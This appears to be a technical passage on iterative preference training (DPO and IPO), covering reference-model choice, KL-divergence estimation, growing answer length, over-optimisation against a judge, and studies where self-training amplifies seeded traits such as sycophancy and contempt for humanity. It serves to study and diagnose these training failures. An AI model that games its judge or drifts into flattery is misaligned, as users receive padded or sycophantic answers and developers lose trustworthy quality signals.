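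They then ran 3,000 rounds of the update on each matrix. Increasing $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ strengthened the oscillations on the cyclic matrices, though how much varied widely between matrices. On the transitive matrices, the same increases drove the entropy close to zero. When they replaced the exact probabilities of two example matrices with estimates from five simulated labels per pair, they saw the same kinds of behaviour. DPO simulations also oscillated and collapsed, but $\alpha$ affected the strength of the oscillations much less than it did with IPO.

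More detailed runs varied $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. On the transitive matrices, more on-policy sampling slightly raised the final entropy for both IPO and DPO. Reducing the on-policy share is therefore not a reliable way to prevent collapse.

These simulations update four probabilities with an exact formula and train no language model. They check that the theory describes its own equations at realistic preference strengths, but they don't test how a network generalises between prompts. The 118 cyclic matrices also don't measure how often people's preferences are circular, because the cycles come from judging different pairs by different attributes. Even with this method, only 1.6% of the prompts produced a cycle.

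### Why the two analyses reach different conclusions

Kim and colleagues' setting corresponds to $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ with Bradley–Terry preferences. Under those conditions, the exact DPO optimum is the same in every round, whichever responses the policy samples, so a single round with unlimited labels would reach it. Repeated rounds help in their analysis only because labels are limited and a better policy makes better use of them.

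With a fixed reference and Bradley–Terry preferences, the analysis by Chen and colleagues would show no benefit from further rounds, because it has no sampling error to reduce. The instabilities they find appear when the target moves, either because the reference follows the policy or because preferences depart from Bradley–Terry. A fixed reference protects against the unlimited build-up that causes full collapse, but not against cycles. In the circular example with $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, exact DPO is unstable for any $\beta$ below about 0.69. The fast convergence that Kim and colleagues prove therefore depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption as much as on the fixed reference.

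### Choosing the reference, the sample mix and β

For a long run, the safest choice is to keep some weight on the original model. This is easy to do, because the loss can use a weighted average of two log-probabilities for each response:

$$\alpha\log\pi_t(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The missing normalising constant cancels, as it does in DPO. INPO's loss already has this form. A developer who increases $\alpha$ should also increase $\beta$ so that $\beta(1-\alpha)$ stays the same. For example, $\beta = 0.1$ with a fixed reference corresponds to $\beta = 0.2$ with $\alpha = 0.5$ and to $\beta = 1$ with $\alpha = 0.9$.

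The soft refresh in Trust-Region DPO does not provide this protection, although Chen and colleagues cite the method as an example of a mixed reference. It averages the policy with the previous reference, not the original model, so the reference moves further at every refresh. With exact updates and constant rewards, this slows the collapse but does not stop it.

A few full refreshes are much less risky than the limit theorems might suggest, because real training usually stops well short of the optimum in each round. Gorbatovski and colleagues also got better results by refreshing. Refreshing becomes dangerous when it continues for many rounds without anything to keep the policy close to its starting point.

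Most of the samples should come from the current policy, since it usually generates the most informative pairs. Adding pairs from a fixed source makes sense if that source covers useful responses that the policy rarely generates, or if the rounds have begun to cycle. If they have, halving the on-policy share has the same effect on stability near the equilibrium as doubling $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ or a smaller $\alpha$ works better against collapse than changing the sample mix.

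The numerical thresholds do not transfer to a language model because they were derived for a short list of responses with known preferences, or for fixed features, and for rounds that each reach their exact optimum. The directions of the effects are more reliable. A developer can check for trouble by saving the model after every round and comparing it with several earlier ones.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a cycle. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, every round beats the one before it, with win rates of 53%, 57%, 64%, 58% and 69%, but the policy from round 5 wins only 35% of its comparisons with the policy from round 2. When a run collapses, repeated samples for the same prompt become nearly identical. If win rates against all recent rounds stay near 50% and the variety of the samples is stable, the run has probably settled, and another round is unlikely to help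 unless it uses a larger batch or a better judge.

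## Detecting and limiting drift from the original model

Over repeated training rounds, a model can settle into habits that the developer did not intend the preference labels to teach, such as very long answers or constant flattery. Drift is any such unintended change. Measuring it requires a saved copy of the original model, because once the reference model is updated, the log-ratios in the training log measure only the distance from the previous round's model.

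### Estimating KL divergence from samples

The KL divergence of the current policy from the original model is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the original model. To estimate it, the developer samples responses from the policy at temperature 1 without top-p, scores each one under both models, and averages the differences. The table shows this calculation for five responses with invented log-probabilities.

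| Response | Current model | Original model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −92 | −98 | 6 |
| 2 | −110 | −113 | 3 |
| 3 | −85 | −93 | 8 |
| 4 | −121 | −119 | −2 |
| 5 | −104 | −109 | 5 |
| Average | | | 4 |

The estimated divergence from these five responses is 4 nats, with a standard error of 1.7. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 1,450 responses. Another sample of five might give a negative average, although the true divergence is never negative.

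Many training libraries avoid negative values with an estimator that Schulman proposed in 2020. It adds $e^{-h} - 1$ to each log-ratio $h$. The added term averages zero over the policy's responses, and the sum is never negative. In the example, Schulman's estimate is 4.5. But if the log-ratio of response 4 were −8, the plain average would fall to 2.8 and Schulman's estimate would rise to 598.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes a steadier estimate than the plain average of log-probability ratios over sampled responses. At every position in a sampled response, the method computes the exact divergence between the current and original models' next-token distributions, then adds these values up. Suppose the current model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the original gives each 0.5. The plain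 method records the log ratio for the sampled token, which is 0.59 for the first token and −1.61 for the second. The new method always records the average of the two weighted by the current model's probabilities, 0.37. Its estimate is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the plain average.

In a test on a GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews, the plain average gave a divergence of 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The per-token method gave the same value with a standard deviation of 0.11, about the same improvement as doubling the number of samples. Schulman's version gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The worst errors came from occasional negative reviews, to which the original model assigned far higher probability than the trained one did. The per-token method adds little computation, but it needs both models' full next-token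 distributions.

A KL estimate measures how far the policy has moved from the original model, but not in which direction. It also grows with the length of the answers, and it increases very little when a behaviour disappears. If the original model expresses doubt in 5% of its answers and the policy never does, but is otherwise unchanged, the divergence is only 0.05 nats. If the original model gives 100 answers with equal probability and the policy always gives the same one of them, the divergence is still only 4.6 nats.

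### Length, variety, perplexity and a second judge

Average response length is the easiest additional measure to compute. It can't distinguish useful detail from padding, and it can stay constant while the style changes, though sentence length sometimes reveals such a change.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, measure variety by the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. They take five samples per prompt, average the negative log-probability per token, and exponentiate. For example, an average log-probability of −0.27 gives a branching factor of 1.3. The measure reflects wording more than content, so many phrasings of one opinion can produce a high value.

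The perplexity of the policy's text under the original model measures how unlikely that model is to produce the text. The logarithm of this perplexity is the policy's entropy per token plus the KL divergence per token. If the entropy falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while the divergence rises from 0 to 0.10, the perplexity stays at 1.35. Perplexity can therefore miss drift when the policy's text also becomes less varied. Repetition within a text also lowers perplexity, and Roe and colleagues reduce this effect by scoring short blocks of text without the text before them.

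A second judge that isn't used in training can show whether the answers are still improving. It should come from a different model family and use different training data, because judges with similar training often share biases. It loses some independence if the developer uses its scores to choose checkpoints or tune $\beta$, so people should also read a sample of answers from time to time.

### Growing length

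In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) show how quickly responses can become too long. They trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, for three rounds, using a 34-billion-parameter reward model to judge responses. The first round used existing responses from a public dataset, and the other two used pairs of the policy's own responses. The reference model was always the latest policy.

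Their remedy adds the difference in length to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)] + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With the paper's $\alpha$ of 0.02, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 2 inside the sigmoid. The pair starts with a label likelihood of 0.88 and has little influence. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the label likelihood starts at 0.12 and the pair gets about seven times as much weight. At the optimum, this is equivalent to subtracting 0.02 from the reward for every token. The length penalty in DICE changes which responses form a pair, whereas this one leaves the pairs and labels alone.

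The penalty applied only from the second round, because answers after the first round were already about as long as those of leading models. The table compares the final models. The "single-round DPO" model was trained only on the first round's pairs.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 | 13.0% | 6.59 |
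| Single-round DPO | 29.6% | 30.4% | – | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Without the penalty, the model had the highest raw win rate, but its answers contained meaningless repetition and it did worse than single-round DPO on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The penalty corrected the answer length and improved every score except the raw win rate, which favors long answers.

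The penalty did not prevent all drift. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.0% to 73.7% in the first round, then fell to 66.4% and 65.8%. The fall began when the penalty and the self-generated pairs were introduced together, so either could be the cause. Shorter solutions may leave out steps that the model needs, but a reward model for chat may also be unreliable at scoring mathematics. Shen and colleagues saw similar growth in length with AIPO and also changed the loss to limit it.

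### Overfitting to the judge

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns higher scores from the judge even on new prompts, but beyond some point higher scores no longer mean better answers. Testing on new prompts with the same judge therefore won't reveal the problem.

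Wolf and colleagues observed this directly by comparing the scores of their small reward models with those of the large one that stood in for human labellers. In the first round, the large model's scores fell sharply and turned negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. Retraining the small reward model on responses from each new policy narrowed the gap between the two models' scores, but some over-optimisation remained after four rounds.

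They also compared the full distributions of scores, since averages can hide errors among the few highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence. This matters especially for DPO with best-and-worst pairs, because the chosen responses come from the top of the distribution.

Combining reward models helped, but only when they were large enough. With 70 million parameters per model, averaging the scores of all the models trained so far was no better than using the newest one. With 160 million, taking either the average or the lowest score worked much better and came close to matching a single reward model trained on all the labels so far.

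These experiments used PPO and a very weak KL penalty, so 200 nats is not a general danger threshold. Most iterative DPO recipes also keep the same judge throughout, so they lack the correction that retraining provided here.

### When chosen and rejected responses become alike

The policy can also learn little from later rounds. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama 3.1 8B through four rounds of training on response pairs that the model wrote and graded itself. GPT-4o-mini scored the chosen and rejected responses from every round. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two responses became more similar.

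The paper connects this similarity to the DPO gradient. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected responses, then under a smoothness assumption

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|.$$

The left-hand side is the size of the bracketed term in the DPO gradient. The weight multiplying that term is at most $\beta$, so the whole gradient goes to zero as the two representations converge, provided that $C$, which depends on the pair, stays bounded. The theorem doesn't establish how weak the gradient was at the similarity that Wang and colleagues measured.

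Label errors may matter just as much, because they become more common as the score gap narrows. Pairs of similar responses are also more prone to likelihood displacement, so the remaining updates may do harm.

Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the two responses apart by using older and newer models. One round for a set of 5,000 prompts works as follows:

1. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven responses to every prompt, and the current model grades all 14.
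2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses to each prompt.
4. If the future model's best response scores higher than the chosen one, it takes its place.
5. DPO trains the current model on the improved pairs, and the future model is no longer needed.

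Each round includes two training runs, so the researchers compare two rounds of this method with four ordinary ones.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0 | 8.7% | 6.3% | 4.81 |
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.9% | 8.8% | 5.66 |
| With original-model rejections | 4 | 25.7% | 13.4% | 5.88 |
| Full method | 2 | 27.9% | 14.6% | 5.89 |

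The rejected responses from the original model account for most of the improvement and are much simpler to add than the future model. The full method also raised the length-corrected win rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 21.5% to 34.0%. The gain was only 3.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B and practically zero for Llama 3.2 3B.

In *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) give a nearly opposite explanation for a similar stall. They studied SPIN, which always uses human answers as the chosen responses. After the first round, the log-probabilities of Zephyr-7B's outputs hardly changed between rounds, although they remained far from those of the human answers. The researchers argue that this large initial difference makes the loss small and the gradient weak.

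That argument is inconsistent with the loss. SPIN resets the reference model to the current model in every round, so every pair starts with a loss of $\log 2$ and half the maximum weight. The paper's trainable noise, which makes the rejected response less likely under the reference model, can therefore at most double a pair's starting weight.

Its other explanation, that SPIN was pushing the model away from many good answers, is more convincing. GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of the model's answers as at least as good as the human ones. Yang and colleagues have a stronger model decide which answer is better before each round. With both changes, Zephyr-7B's win rate against the baseline was 29.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate, as judged by GPT-4.

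### Amplified traits

A policy may also exaggerate a trait it already has. Roe and colleagues tested this by seeding each model with one of seven traits and then training it repeatedly on its own outputs. The traits were mystical "bliss", bad financial advice (which they call misalignment), hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, pessimism about NVIDIA's share price, and contempt for humanity. GPT-4o-mini graded answers to 12 questions per trait, scoring trait strength and coherence from 1 to 100. They counted a fine-tuning run as amplification if the trait rose at least 15 points above its seeded level in the fourth cycle or later.

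They compared three kinds of training:

| Training | Each cycle starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on chat answers | Usually the initial model | Traits mostly persist or fade |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic documents | Initial model | Amplification in 12 of 270 trials |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic documents | Latest model | No significant amplification |
| DPO | Latest model | Reliable amplification of some traits |
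| DPO | Initial model | Little or no amplification |

In supervised fine-tuning, amplification was rare and very fragile. The lucky trait grew when the researchers seeded it with 24 examples and sampled 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When they repeated several of the successful settings with new random seeds, amplification returned in 43 of 170 runs that reused the original seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 runs that also retrained it. Larger samples helped traits persist, for up to 20 cycles in one test, but did not make them stronger.

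The document experiments covered three traits and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Of the 12 cases of amplification, five involved bliss, five NVIDIA and two misalignment. In the clearest examples, each cycle used only 30 documents, and using 50 stopped the growth.

The DPO experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In the first cycle, the model trained on 100 pairs, with examples of the trait as the chosen responses and the initial model's answers as the rejected ones. In each later cycle, the latest model wrote 40 to 160 chosen responses, and the initial model again wrote the rejected ones. The lucky and bliss traits grew strongly, sometimes to an extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew.

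Amplification in fine-tuning usually made the answers incoherent, and some models ended up writing almost nothing but emojis. DPO models stayed more coherent, which makes their drift harder to notice. Their branching factor rose at first, so a check for lost variety would have missed the change. Sentence length was a better warning sign because it had collapsed by the fourth cycle in the example the researchers examined.

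These pairs always favour the newer model's output. No judge compares the answers, so the experiment simulates users who prefer every update regardless of content. An ordinary judge would reward a trait only if it favoured the trait or something that accompanied it. Sycophancy is a plausible real case because users may consistently prefer agreement, but the DPO experiments did not test it.

A short calculation shows why these pairs are so powerful. If the chosen responses come from the latest policy $\pi_{j-1}$ and the rejected ones from the initial model $\pi_0$, the exact DPO solution is

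$$\pi_j(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model from which the cycle begins, and also its reference model. Suppose seeding has doubled the odds that an answer shows the trait, and $\beta = 1$. If each cycle continues from the latest policy, the odds are 4, 16 and then 256 times their original value over the next three cycles. If each cycle restarts from the initial model, they stay at twice the original value.

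With a $\beta$ below 1, however, the exact solution amplifies the trait even after a restart. At $\beta = 0.5$, restarting gives the same sequence of 4, 16 and 256. Roe and colleagues used values between 0.025 and 0.4 and showed the model each pair only once, so restarting probably helped because training was too short to reach the optimum. When they combined a constant learning rate with a much larger dataset, the trait did grow after restarts, though it stopped growing after the second cycle. Restarting is a sensible precaution, but it may protect much less in a long training run.

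### Should the original model supply the rejected responses?

The original model's responses provide useful contrast in Temporal Self-Rewarding and are part of the setup that produces amplification in the experiments by Roe and colleagues. Both results make sense because training against the original model reinforces whatever distinguishes the newer model from it, including real improvements and accidental habits.

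The two methods differ in how they assign labels. In Temporal Self-Rewarding, the original model's response is rejected only if it gets the lowest grade. This gives some protection at first, but as the policy improves by its own standards, the original model will supply more of the rejected responses, and the labels will increasingly favour the newer model by default. Wang and colleagues ran only two rounds of the full method and measured benchmark scores, so traits could have grown unnoticed. The average answer on AlpacaEval 2 was also 10% longer than with ordinary self-rewarding.

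Amplification doesn't require the original model either. Roe and colleagues got similar results when the rejected responses came from the model two cycles earlier. It seems to matter more that training continues from the latest weights and that the newer response is always the preferred one.

A developer who wants the extra contrast can therefore have an independent judge compare the responses and allow the original model's response to win. Counting how often a trait appears in the chosen and in the rejected responses before training also helps. If 30% of chosen responses contain flattery and only 10% of rejected ones do, the pairs favour flattery even if the judge never mentions it. Neither study tests whether balancing the pairs in this way preserves the gains in quality.

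### Loops of several models

Policies often learn from other models' outputs as well as their own. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that repeatedly train on mixtures of real data, synthetic data from both models, and human-selected synthetic data. The models minimise an ordinary training loss on this data instead of a preference loss. The system converges to a single stable point if the share of real data is large enough for both models and the loss functions satisfy standard smoothness and convexity conditions.

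Earlier work had shown that more human selection improves alignment when a model learns only from itself. With two models, more selection can make it worse. Suppose that selection directly raises one model's accuracy by 1 unit and lowers its warmth by 2, and that the second model passes back 80% of every change as a change in the other trait. Once the loop settles, the changes $a$ in accuracy and $w$ in warmth satisfy

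$$a = 1 + 0.8w, \qquad w = -2 + 0.8a.$$

The solution is $a = -1.67$ and $w = -3.33$, so accuracy falls even though people selected for it. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a text model and an image model, but its coupling is so strong that repeated updates would move away from the stable point. The invented example above converges, so the reversal doesn't require an unstable loop.

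They also observed a reversal when training two image generators on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. A colour score simulated people's preferences, favouring warm colours for one model and cool colours for the other. Increasing the share of selected images in the warm model's data from 50% to 60% raised its score when the cool model supplied at most 30% of its synthetic data, but lowered its score in a setting where the cool model supplied more. In that setting, many of the additional "selected" images reflected the cool model's preferences.

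A test with two small Qwen language models had a milder result. One model summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on the other's kind of input. Each improved on the inputs it trained on but hardly changed on its own task.

Preference datasets that combine responses from many models, or labels from several groups of people, could create similar conflicts. Developers who record the source of every response and label can find these conflicts more easily by removing one source at a time and repeating a short training run.

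### Diagnosing drift

The same symptom can have several causes, so the table lists the most likely one first to check.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers grow longer every round | The judge favours length | Compare chosen and rejected lengths, and raw and length-corrected win rates | Penalise length when choosing pairs or in the loss |
| The training judge's score rises while a second judge's falls | Overfitting to the judge | Have people compare answers from several rounds | Return to the best earlier checkpoint, and retrain the judge on old and new labels |
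| Chosen and rejected responses get nearly equal scores | The policy's samples have become too similar | Have an outside judge score pairs from every round | Use harder prompts or more samples, or add some responses from the original model |
| Log-probabilities hardly change between rounds | Many wrong labels, or too little training | Relabel a sample of pairs with a stronger judge | Correct the labels before changing the loss |
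| A trait becomes more common | The labels favour the trait, or always favour newer outputs | Count the trait in chosen and rejected responses | Balance the pairs, and consider restarting from the original model |
| Sentences become short and repetitive | A trait or style has reached an extreme | Track sentence length and perplexity on short blocks | Return to an earlier checkpoint and increase $\beta$ |
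| Repeated samples are almost identical | Many reference refreshes, or weak regularisation | Track the branching factor and read several samples per prompt | Keep weight on the original reference model |
| Both responses in each pair become less likely | Likelihood displacement | Sample new responses and see what has replaced them | Add a likelihood term, or remove near-identical pairs |
| More human selection lowers the score | Data from another source reflects different preferences | Remove one source at a time | Separate the sources, and use more human-written data |
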